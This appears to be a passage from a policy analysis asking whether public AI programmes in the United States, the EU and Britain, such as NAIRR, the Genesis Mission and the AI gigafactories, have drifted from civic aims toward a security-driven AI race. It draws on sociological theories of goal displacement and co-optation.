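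Sitaraman and Pascal also expect public AI to exist alongside private AI, not replace it, and they would have public employees do much of the work that the commission wanted to buy from leading companies. They call for a "sprint" on public AI, but it aims to build public capacity in general. They cite the Manhattan Project, along with the Apollo programme, the internet and the rapid development of Covid vaccines, as evidence that government can innovate. This does not mean they want another Manhattan Project, although advocates of a state AGI project could approvingly quote the same sentence.

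These restraints could disappear when other people take up the proposal, since Congress can fund a data centre without passing a privacy law. *The Global Rise of Public AI*, which Sitaraman wrote with Karun Parek for Vanderbilt in 2025, leaves regulation out of its definition of public AI. The paper compares programmes in many countries, which is a good reason to define the term narrowly, so the omission is not evidence that Sitaraman had lost interest in regulation. But under the new definition a government could have a great deal of public AI and none of the safeguards that he and Pascal had attached to it. The paper also observes that arguments about national security and self-sufficiency had become prominent among supporters of public AI.

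### Lockwood's doubts about government

Lockwood was a contractor in government supercomputing and now works in the AI infrastructure business. He says he is not an expert in AI or policy, and public AI would compete with his employer's industry. His experience is still relevant because few people in this debate have worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such people exist in AI. To match private salaries, government would have to pay some researchers more than the president. It would also need a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, or anyone it trained would leave once a company made a better offer. Sitaraman and Pascal regard the need to rebuild government's technical workforce as an advantage of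 their plan, but they do not explain how government would recruit these people.

Lockwood is equally doubtful about the government's computers. He would like to see one of the top ten supercomputers at a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than run a few training steps and publish a paper. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.) He also asks what happens to a government data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. A private company loses a lot of money if its chips sit idle for even a few days, and its shareholders would not tolerate that.

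Lockwood answers each of the authors' reasons for putting public employees first. He thinks the companies guard their frontier facilities at least as well as government guards classified data centres, because both fear foreign spies. He argues that a superintelligence would be so expensive to run that no company would release it to the public as soon as it worked. He also argues that government looks good at guarding nuclear weapons partly because private companies are not allowed to compete. This last point is a fair criticism of the comparison with nuclear weapons. His claim about security is weaker, since he offers no evidence for it and Aschenbrenner, who had worked inside OpenAI, believed the opposite.

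Sitaraman and Pascal had also warned that a contractor might withhold critical services over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so. In February 2026, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of its model Claude. Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance of civilians and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute weakens Lockwood's objection and supports Sitaraman and Pascal's prediction that private companies can obstruct government policy. It also makes their remedy less reassuring to anyone who agreed with Anthropic, because a government with its own frontier model would not have needed a company's consent.

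Lockwood's case against a government-built model is strong, but it does not necessarily lead back to civic public AI. If officials accept that the state needs a frontier model but cannot hire the people to build one, they can pay a leading company instead. That is close to what the commission proposed. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as subsidies, dependence on government contracts, compute allocation and security vetoes, and rarely with seizure. By that broad definition, he thinks the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Many of these measures are ordinary industrial policy and can stop well short of a state project. But they could also lead to one through private companies, without any civic programme changing its purpose.

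### Why organisations lose sight of their goals

A programme can also drift without anyone being persuaded by a new argument. Sociologists have studied such drift for decades, and their best-known explanation is goal displacement, in which an organisation starts to treat its means as ends.

Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described how staff in a bureaucracy come to follow rules even when this defeats the rules' purpose. The organisation needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it, and they become attached to the rules themselves. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on an American expedition, had interrupted the required five years of residence.

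In public AI, the frontier model could go the same way as the residence rule. Suppose a government decides to train a large model because safety researchers need something to study, so it hires hundreds of engineers and buys a computer designed for training. Once the model is finished, the engineers need another project, and the obvious one is a bigger model. After a few rounds of this, the people running the programme may judge it by its models and no longer ask whether the safety researchers needed them.

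Merton's theory also suggests a reason for optimism, because the officials he describes take pride in their work and resist changes that outsiders impose. If a computing centre has spent ten years giving machine time to university scientists under a settled procedure, its staff may fight an order to convert it into an AGI laboratory. The danger of displacement is probably greater in a new programme that starts by building models than in an old one set up to serve researchers.

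Philip Selznick, a student of Merton's, paid more attention to pressure from outside. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development corporation that won over powerful local interests and ended up opposing conservation policies it was supposed to promote (Besharov and Khurana, 2012, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*). Selznick called this co-optation. An organisation brings outsiders into its work to gain their support, and in return they gain influence over what it does (*Institutionalization*, a guide to his work by the podcast Talking About Organizations). Looking back half a century later, Selznick (2000), in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

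This theory predicts that public programmes will drift towards whoever they depend on, which need not be the military. A centre that depends on universities might neglect small businesses, and one that depends on free cloud time might avoid offending the cloud companies. Applying Selznick to public AI therefore means asking whose support it would need. At least five pressures could push public AI programmes towards security agencies or the frontier.

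#### Budgets

Supporters of an expensive civic programme have a reason to describe it as a security programme, because more legislators may then vote for it. The programme can later be obliged to fit that description, when the same legislators ask what it has done for national security. An early sign of this change would be a budget request that mentions China before any users, and a later one would be a transfer of control over the programme's funding from science committees to defence committees.

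However, security arguments do not always win funding for civilian research. The US National Security Commission on AI called for $32 billion in non-defence AI research by the 2026 fiscal year, but actual investment has been about a tenth of that, according to Lawfare. Supporters could conclude that the security argument is useless or that they need to offer more actual security work, and only the second conclusion leads to drift.

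#### Shared machines

Governments already own some large computers, and extending an existing site costs less than building a new one. In the United States, the obvious host is the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for nuclear weapons. Sitaraman and Pascal welcome a proposed programme there that would combine scientific discovery, energy research, AI safety and national security. Putting civic work in such a department could change that work, even if the decision looks purely technical. Besharov and Khurana stress that technical decisions can change an organisation's character, and that well-meaning leaders often fail to notice.

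A shift in machine time from civilian to classified work would be evidence of drift. If civilian researchers had 60% of the machine's time in its first year and 20% in its fifth, with classified work taking up the difference, the programme would have changed in practice even under the same charter. Sharing a machine with weapons scientists isn't drift in itself, particularly if they were using it first.

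#### Secrecy

A security project has to keep some information from rivals, and each restriction reduces the number of people who can use or criticise the system. Merton observed that bureaucracies tend to avoid public discussion of their techniques even when they discuss their policies openly. They justify this by citing the need to hide information from economic competitors or hostile foreign powers. A public body that built frontier models could give both reasons for secrecy.

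Some people already want public compute mainly for secret work. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that shortages of classified compute delay or end government AI projects, and asks Congress to expand secure capacity quickly. That request is reasonable for agencies that handle sensitive data. It would harm public AI if the new capacity replaced open capacity, or if rules written for the classified machines spread to the others. Outside researchers would then need clearances to log in or permission to publish their results.

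#### A rival as the yardstick

Wider access and better research are harder to measure than how many months one model is behind another. A manager who needs a number for the annual report may therefore choose the gap with China or with the leading private laboratory. A model for a minority language or for hospital records does nothing to close that gap, so the manager then moves engineers from it to the next large training run.

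A target set by a rival also has no end point. A programme can finish delivering a promised amount of compute to 5,000 researchers, but if it promises to stay ahead, it must speed up whenever its rival does. Of all the pressures, this one comes closest to making a public body race, because a delay for safety tests would count as failure on the body's own main measure. Readers can check for this pressure in a programme's reports to its funders, especially those from years when its model fell behind.

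#### Staff and suppliers

If Lockwood is right about the labour market, a public programme would have to recruit many of its senior people from the frontier companies, at least on temporary contracts. They would bring skills that government lacks, and probably also the companies' idea of good work, which is to build the most capable model as soon as possible. Merton borrows the term "trained incapacity" for training that suited an earlier job but leads people to do the wrong thing in a new one. An engineer who has spent five years trying to beat rival models may struggle to see why a public laboratory should settle for an older model.

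Sitaraman and Parek describe how the National AI Research Resource pilot relied mainly on donations from companies and other private bodies, including computing from Amazon and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect such outsourcing to leave government knowing less about AI and less able to buy or regulate it. Government would then have to rely on advice about what to buy from companies that profit when it buys more. Contracts would show whether officials can change supplier without stopping work, and job histories would show how many managers came from the companies they now buy from and how many go back.

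## Has American public AI capacity drifted toward a race?

By December 2026 the United States had a small civic programme of public AI and a much larger federal science programme that officials described as part of a race. The civic programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), gives university researchers computing time, data and models. The Department of Energy leads the larger one, the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, including nuclear weapons science. Neither programme is trying to build AGI. So far the race has changed how officials talk about these programmes much more than what the programmes build.

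### NAIRR's plan and its donated computers

At the end of 2020, Congress asked for a plan for NAIRR in an AI research law passed as part of the annual defence bill. The National Security Commission on AI also supported the idea before NAIRR had a budget, but NAIRR's purpose was civic. The task force that wrote the plan reported in January 2023 that advanced AI research was often limited to large companies and rich universities, and it wanted to give other researchers access. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including about $2.25 billion for computing, data and related services, with new purchases every two years because AI hardware ages quickly. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, would oversee the resource, and an independent organisation would run it.

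Congress did not provide the money. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot instead, and it opened in January 2024 with computers that federal agencies already had and resources donated by companies. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Together the two gifts came to less than 2% of the cost the task force had estimated. They still mattered because the pilot had so little money of its own and the government's supercomputers had few of the newest AI chips.

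Donated credits work only at the company that issued them. A researcher who spends two years building software on Microsoft's cloud has a reason to stay there as a paying customer when the credits run out, and NSF cannot renew them on its own. Narechania and Sitaraman had worried about this when they refused to count rented time on the dominant firms' machines as a public option. The federal supercomputers in the pilot do meet their standard, so NAIRR was partly a public option and partly a distributor of corporate donations.

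The pilot also had a section called NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy ran for research on confidential data such as medical records. Restricted access can serve an entirely civic purpose, so security rules in a public programme do not show that it has drifted towards a race.

The pilot supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of researchers and students (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. They will manage the national portal, connect suppliers of computing and data, train users and collect feedback.

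The choice of operators is good evidence that NAIRR has kept its purpose. Both are university centres with long experience of serving academic scientists, and if Merton was right about bureaucracies, their staff would resist an order to do something very different. But an operations centre coordinates computers that other people own, and does not supply the billions of dollars' worth of hardware the task force wanted. The programme is now more permanent, but it is not much more independent, because it still relies on more than 25 private and non-profit partners.

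### FASST, the Energy Department's proposal

In July 2024 the Department of Energy proposed its own programme, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. Sitaraman and Pascal welcomed it in their security case for public AI. The department wanted to prepare its scientific data for training, build larger AI computers, develop trustworthy models and apply them to energy, science and national security. The Biden administration requested $455 million for this kind of work in the 2025 fiscal year. A Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it expired with that Congress.

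FASST is important mainly because it shows where Genesis came from. It already combined civilian and security work under a Democratic president. It had "security" in its name from the start, and the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons as well as studying climate and fusion. Genesis, under a Republican president, is also a mixed programme, so the move from FASST to Genesis did not militarise a civic programme.

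### What the Genesis order tells the government to build

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported that members of the administration also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme's.

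The order's practical instructions are much narrower. The secretary of energy must build an "American Science and Security Platform" combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The platform's models are to be "domain-specific", meaning that each learns from one type of scientific data. A model trained on the properties of alloys, for example, might predict which new alloy would survive inside a fusion reactor, but it could not write software or manage a company. The order also calls for agents that test hypotheses and automate research. These agents need more general abilities, but the government can get those abilities from companies that already sell them.

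The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields including biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It gave him 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order opens by describing a race, but it does not mention China, AGI or superintelligence.

The security clauses require the secretary to run the platform in line with its "national security and competitiveness mission", which means following the applicable rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators face strict controls on access to data, models and computers, and the department must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to anyone who wants to use the platform. The Institute for Law & AI listed these requirements in a commentary and inferred that the administration expects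 Genesis to support research that raises complex security and safety questions as well as research of high scientific value.

Suppose a university chemist wants to use a Genesis model that the laboratories trained partly on export-controlled data. She would have to pass a check, her foreign doctoral students might fail one, and she might not be allowed to take the model home or publish everything she learned from it. These restrictions would fall on the people public AI is supposed to serve. But the order does not classify the whole platform. It also requires an annual report on how many student researchers take part and what scientific publications result, measures that a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to use. Whether the platform stays reasonably open will depend on how many users the department turns away and how much of the work it classifies, which the order leaves undecided.

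### Over $5 billion, 278 projects

On 22 July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave the largest figure attached to Genesis, describing commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. These commitments included datasets and the use of facilities as well as research awards and future funding opportunities. The order itself had provided no money, since everything in it was subject to congressional appropriations.

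Individual grants are much smaller. The Energy Department committed over $320 million in December 2025 to AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories, and in March 2026 it invited applications for another $293 million, according to GovConWire. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 projects. If the whole $293 million went to those projects, the average award was just over $1 million. In October the department announced a further $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

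A million dollars can pay for a small team to train a model of battery chemistry, but not for a serious attempt at a frontier model, which already cost more than $100 million to train in 2023. The administration also divided this much money among 278 teams, which it would not have done if it were concentrating its money on a single decisive system.

The 18 scientific challenges that the White House published in July are just as scattered. They include the causes of chronic disease, rare childhood cancers, the electricity grid, the lifespan of roads and bridges, and 150 petabytes of data from space telescopes and probes. Three concern nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics. One is for the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional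 and nuclear weapon components. Another is to develop AI that can trace the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source.

Genesis therefore does military work, and the Pentagon also takes part in some challenges that sound civilian, such as finding new uses for existing drugs. But this would be an ordinary arms programme even if nobody had proposed AGI, since the weapons laboratories have used the best available computers for decades. The microelectronics challenge probably has the clearest connection to an AI race. It aims to restore American leadership in semiconductors and produce much more efficient chips, including chips for AI. If the challenge succeeds, Genesis could speed up the race without entering it, because private AI laboratories could train larger models for the same money.

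### The companies' share

Genesis depends on companies more heavily than the NAIRR pilot did. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which outside organisations join the programme. By October, 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, along with contributions from Anthropic and Google. The July and October figures must overlap, because officials gave a total of $2.5 billion in November.

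These contributions are in kind, and a company's list price for computing credits can be far above the cost of providing them. Some of their stated value also pays for the donor's own staff. Of the $60 million Microsoft promised, $20 million will go on engineering, deployment and help with adopting its products, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Host (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue.

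Officials also required large teams applying for the $293 million to have a private-sector partner, and encouraged small teams to find one. Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits took part in the 278 winning projects.

The co-optation that Selznick described could therefore come from chip makers and AI laboratories at least as much as from the Pentagon. An official who receives a billion dollars' worth of tools from Nvidia has a reason to design the platform around Nvidia's chips, and later to avoid policies that Nvidia opposes. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But Genesis is unlikely to become a rival to the private laboratories, since they supply it.

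### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake, then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that tells executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

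The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it did not raise the government's technical ambitions. Giella (2026) quotes the statute in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including spam filters. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress, but Giella was still quoting the old one on 6 December.

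The new name makes official documents harder to use as evidence of drift. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that America is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. Under the order's definition, this means only that America is competing in AI, which officials had been saying for years. But a reader who knows the technical meaning of the word would take it as an admission that the government was racing to build machines far more capable than people. Most of the initiatives the site invites visitors to explore are for schools, including a national competition for pupils. The site describes Genesis as the flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, a new label for a programme whose founding order had not changed.

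Agencies have applied the rule unevenly. Giella found that the Energy Department announced Genesis awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. When Senator Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December, he clearly did not mean ordinary AI software. American politicians can therefore use the same word for different things when they call for a ban or a race.

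The words could still lead members of Congress to believe that they are funding Genesis to win a race for superintelligence. If they do, they may eventually ask its director why it has no model to compete with China's. There is little sign of this so far.

### Does the Super Intelligence Force build anything?

Trump first spoke of an "AI Force" on 21 September 2026. *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reports that he compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. A new military service with its own budget and staff could have become a serious competitor in AI, but the Super Intelligence Force he announced two weeks later was a task force.

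Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical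 infrastructure.

None of these accounts describes the Force as having a laboratory, a computing budget or a model to train. Giella credits it with new guidance on corporate compliance, but that guidance comes from the Justice Department. The department has a task force with a similar name, so the guidance may not be the Force's work.

The choice of Clayton as White House AI czar matters more than the powers of the post. He normally oversees the American intelligence agencies, and will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy moves the whole government slightly towards security, although the Genesis order still assigns the Genesis programme to the energy secretary and the White House science adviser. The change would be much more than symbolic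 if Clayton gained authority over who may use the Genesis platform.

The administration's dealings with AI companies that week also suggest it was not setting up a government rival to them. Trump announced a voluntary accord with their executives, under which the industry would largely police itself. At the same event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

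### NAIRR and Genesis side by side

| Question | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs it? | NSF oversees it, and university centres in San Diego and Austin will run its operations; agencies and companies own most of the machines | The Energy Department runs the platform under the general leadership of the White House science adviser; other agencies and companies contribute |
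| Who may use it? | Researchers and students across the country | National laboratories, federal agencies and outside teams that pass vetting, including weapons scientists |
| To whom does it answer? | NSF, and Congress through NSF's budget | The president, who receives an annual report, and Congress through appropriations |
| What counts as success? | More researchers with access to AI resources | Twice the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and American technological dominance |

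The two programmes differ most in whom they serve. NAIRR serves researchers who lack computing power and lets them propose the work, while Genesis seeks people who can solve problems the government has chosen. A historian who wanted to train a model on medieval manuscripts could reasonably apply to NAIRR, but her project wouldn't fit any of the listed Genesis challenges.

Genesis's criteria for success don't fit either column of the table in the first section very well. Doubling scientific productivity is a civic aim, though a vague one, that can be met without beating a rival. The order also mentions "technological dominance", which requires staying ahead of everyone else. The department's public statements have concentrated on productivity.

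### Conversion, parallel growth or displacement?

The evidence suggests that Genesis has not converted NAIRR. Since Genesis started, NAIRR has stayed under NSF, acquired university operators and begun to turn its pilot into permanent infrastructure. If Genesis had converted it, academic users would be losing their places to government projects, or NSF would be asking them to pass security checks designed for the Energy Department's platform.

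However, the two programmes have moved closer. On 22 July 2026 NSF announced that it was joining Genesis and would launch several initiatives to support it. In its statement, the agency stressed American leadership in emerging technologies, but also wider access to research infrastructure. If NSF began to give Genesis challenges priority in allocating NAIRR's computing time, that would be gradual conversion. It would be visible in the records of who received time.

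Conversion may be a greater danger inside the Energy Department. Its largest open-science supercomputers, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, are available to scientists from any institution, and the INCITE programme has long awarded up to 60% of their time through peer review. The Genesis order requires the secretary to put all departmental resources used for the mission into "a secure, unified platform". The order does not abolish INCITE, but if Genesis projects took over its share of the machines, the department would have converted a civic programme that is much older and larger than NAIRR, though little known outside science.

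Parallel growth describes the relationship between NAIRR and Genesis better than drift does. They have different origins, since NAIRR grew out of a task force on access to AI research and Genesis closely resembles FASST. They also have different managers and mostly different rules, and Genesis has grown much faster. Nvidia's offers reflect the difference in scale, with $30 million for NAIRR's pilot in 2024 and $1 billion for Genesis in 2026.

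Those figures also suggest how the larger programme could harm the smaller one. A company that has a limited donation budget and hopes for future contracts will naturally favour the programme that the president talks about. The same could happen with public money. Because the order brought no new appropriation, agencies that wanted to support Genesis in its first months had to use money they already had or expected to receive. If an agency with a fixed research budget promises $100 million to Genesis challenges, it has $100 million less for other work, unless it had planned to do the same research anyway.

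The case for displacement is strongest for American science as a whole. Before the administration launched Genesis, it had cut billions of dollars in federal research funding, and thousands of scientists had lost jobs or grants, according to a story that Briefly summarises. According to Stan, Kratsios published a report in July 2026 urging the government to move research funding from universities towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems. Most of NAIRR's users work at universities.

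But nobody has traced money or machines from NAIRR to Genesis. Neither the cuts that preceded Genesis nor a report recommending a transfer proves that one took place. Most likely, the two programmes grew in parallel while the administration cut science elsewhere, and Genesis has begun to attract money and attention that NAIRR might otherwise have received. That diversion is hard to measure because NAIRR never had the funding its task force requested.

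### Is Genesis an AGI project?

Genesis aims to build scientific models and research tools, so it is not an AGI project. The government directs it and pays for much of it, and its founders invoked the Manhattan Project, but we can't infer its purpose from these facts. It has no general-purpose model of its own to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which supply it with models and computing.

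Genesis also looks very different from the single secure site that Aschenbrenner imagined. It has hundreds of teams, publishes its list of problems and has taken on Japan as a partner through a $1 billion joint programme.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fails on cost. Adjusted for the size of the economy, the $5 billion for Genesis is about 4% of the wartime project's peak-year spending. The $5 billion also includes the use of buildings and datasets the government already owned.

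The Genesis platform might still become the foundation of an AGI project later. The order calls for computers that can support "large-scale model training", and the department would already have vetted staff, secure buildings and contracts with the leading AI companies. A future president could use these to train a general model. But the platform would still need much more computing power, and the government would have to persuade or compel its suppliers to help it compete with them. A large order for chips, or a contract that gave the government ownership of a frontier model's weights, would be better evidence of such a change than any speech about a race.

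By early December 2026, no public report had revealed a federal programme to train a frontier model. A classified programme could exist unreported, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner described would be hard to hide because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and a noticeable share of the world's best chips.

Genesis's director, Darío Gil, said in November that the programme was "limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The White House had requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but both chambers of Congress had rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft allowed at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is only slightly more than the $455 million the Biden administration had requested two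 years earlier, before the White House compared the work to the Manhattan Project.

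## Have Europe and Britain moved the same way?

Public computing in the European Union began with shared supercomputers for scientists. It now also serves industrial policy, independence from foreign suppliers and, since December 2025, defence. Britain has set up a unit to invest in national AI capacity and has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Neither has announced a programme to reach AGI first.

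### From shared supercomputers to gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which it funds jointly with participating countries. Governments founded it in 2018 to share machines that few of them could afford alone, mainly for scientific research.

In 2024 EuroHPC began setting up "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff who help people use them. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 19, which offer free, customised support to start-ups and to small and medium-sized firms. Slides from EuroHPC JU describe a network of public supercomputers that gives AI developers an open environment, which is close to what most advocates of public AI want. But the programme's target sectors included defence from the start. EUbusiness reported that the first call, in 2024, covered "defence and aerospace" alongside healthcare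 and energy.

EU governments gave a different reason for the next step. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave EuroHPC the power to support "AI gigafactories", on the grounds that the existing centres could develop mainly mid-sized models. The governments expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips, and predicted that regions able to build and use such models at scale would lead the world in innovation. Public compute, previously a service for people who lacked it, was now also a way for Europe to compete.

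EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a medium-sized gigafactory to eventually have computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a large one at least 100,000. JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, has about 24,000. These are big machines for a public programme, but a large gigafactory at its minimum size would only match xAI's 2024 cluster as first built.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them that Europe was planning seven gigafactories and expected to raise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The EU could contribute up to €5 billion over two phases and member states would have to match it, which leaves about €20 billion for private investors. The only firm EU commitment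 is around €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest of the EU's share depends on its 2028–2034 budget, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, reported that a fight over that budget was holding up the plan.

### Who may use a gigafactory, and for what?

A private or mixed consortium will own and run each gigafactory. The EU and national governments will act as "anchor customers", promising to buy machine time for a period such as five years to reduce the risk to investors. The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If national governments also pay no more than 17%, public bodies will get at most about a third of the machine time, and the consortium will sell the rest.

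Narechania and Sitaraman would probably have mixed feelings about this. A European-controlled organisation must lead each consortium, which partly answers their objection to renting from the dominant cloud firms. But the big American cloud companies may take blocks of capacity and resell them, and the services they sell need not meet the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site.

The rules for the EU's share of the computing time are clearly civic. Access is free for public bodies, small firms working on their own innovations, and companies doing EU-funded research. EuroHPC's governing board must reserve capacity for EU-funded research projects and step in if one type of user gets far too much of the time. It may also hold an EU-wide competition for free computing time to build open frontier models. The winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities,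 scientists and businesses, which a government seeking a decisive lead over its rivals would be unlikely to require.

Defence work is allowed too. In December 2025 the European Parliament and Council passed *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* as part of a plan to rearm Europe in response to Russia's war against Ukraine. Its preamble, which is not binding, describes gigafactories as future "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. The binding clauses about gigafactories do not mention defence, but other clauses open the Digital Europe Programme, which helps fund EuroHPC, to "dual-use" projects, those with both civilian and military applications.

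Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme and another source of EuroHPC's money, had a stricter rule that its research must focus exclusively on civil applications. Lawmakers kept that rule but made an exception for a scheme that supports start-ups and other small companies. Some of these companies may now get money for critical defence technologies. The exception applies only within the current budget period, and the Commission has to monitor how officials use it.

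The tender specifications allow dual-use work at the gigafactories if the operator adds extra security, but they do not require a gigafactory to handle classified information. A drone manufacturer could therefore train a navigation system there, but a defence ministry could not assume that the site could protect its classified information. EuroHPC's board must also write separate access rules for security projects that use the EU's computing time. The regulation does not limit how much of that time these projects may use, so the access rules could matter more than anything in the preamble.

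The gigafactories cannot have drifted from a civilian purpose, because lawmakers had linked them to defence before anyone built one. The Digital Europe Programme is a better example of mission drift, at least on paper. It began in 2021 without a general objective to support dual-use projects, and lawmakers added one four years later. They did so openly, through legislation, in response to a war on the EU's border rather than a race for AGI.

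The one direct safeguard against further drift is that each gigafactory's consortium needs approval from a public governance body for any significant change in strategic purpose. This body is made up of representatives of the Commission and the governments that fund the gigafactory. The requirement should stop investors from repurposing a public facility, but it would not stop the governments, because their own representatives give the approval.

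### Britain's compute and its renamed institute

British public compute has had more than one purpose from the start. The government announced the AI Research Resource in 2023 and built it around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, that researchers can apply to use. The AI Safety Institute, which the government founded that year to test advanced models, had priority access. This was unusual because it put a state body ahead of academics, but the institute used its priority to study the risks of other developers' models.

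In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved £500 million intended for Britain's AI Research Resource. Five months later it accepted a plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford to expand the resource's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford also wanted programme directors who could steer computing time towards national priorities. Whether that is a civic improvement depends on the priorities, since a director could reserve a month for cancer research or for a military project without an academic panel's approval.

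The Sovereign AI Unit also came out of Clifford's plan. It works with private companies to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI, and the government allocated up to £500 million to it in 2025. "Sovereign" has a looser meaning here than in Brussels, because the unit wants Britain to own part of the industry and have influence over it, which does not require Britain to do without foreign suppliers. One of the unit's first acts was an agreement with Anthropic, an American company, and one of its first investments was OpenBind, a project to collect data on how drug molecules attach to proteins. Its budget is far too small to build a laboratory that could compete with the leading ones.

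In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Some of the institute's remit changed too. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would work more closely with defence scientists and the national cyber security agency. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it shares with the Home Office.

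Much of the institute's work stayed the same. Since its early days it had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so "security" already described a large part of what it did. It also kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and later in 2025 it launched an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who had relied on the institute to investigate discriminatory software lost that help in 2025. But it still tested other developers' models and did not start building a frontier model of its own.

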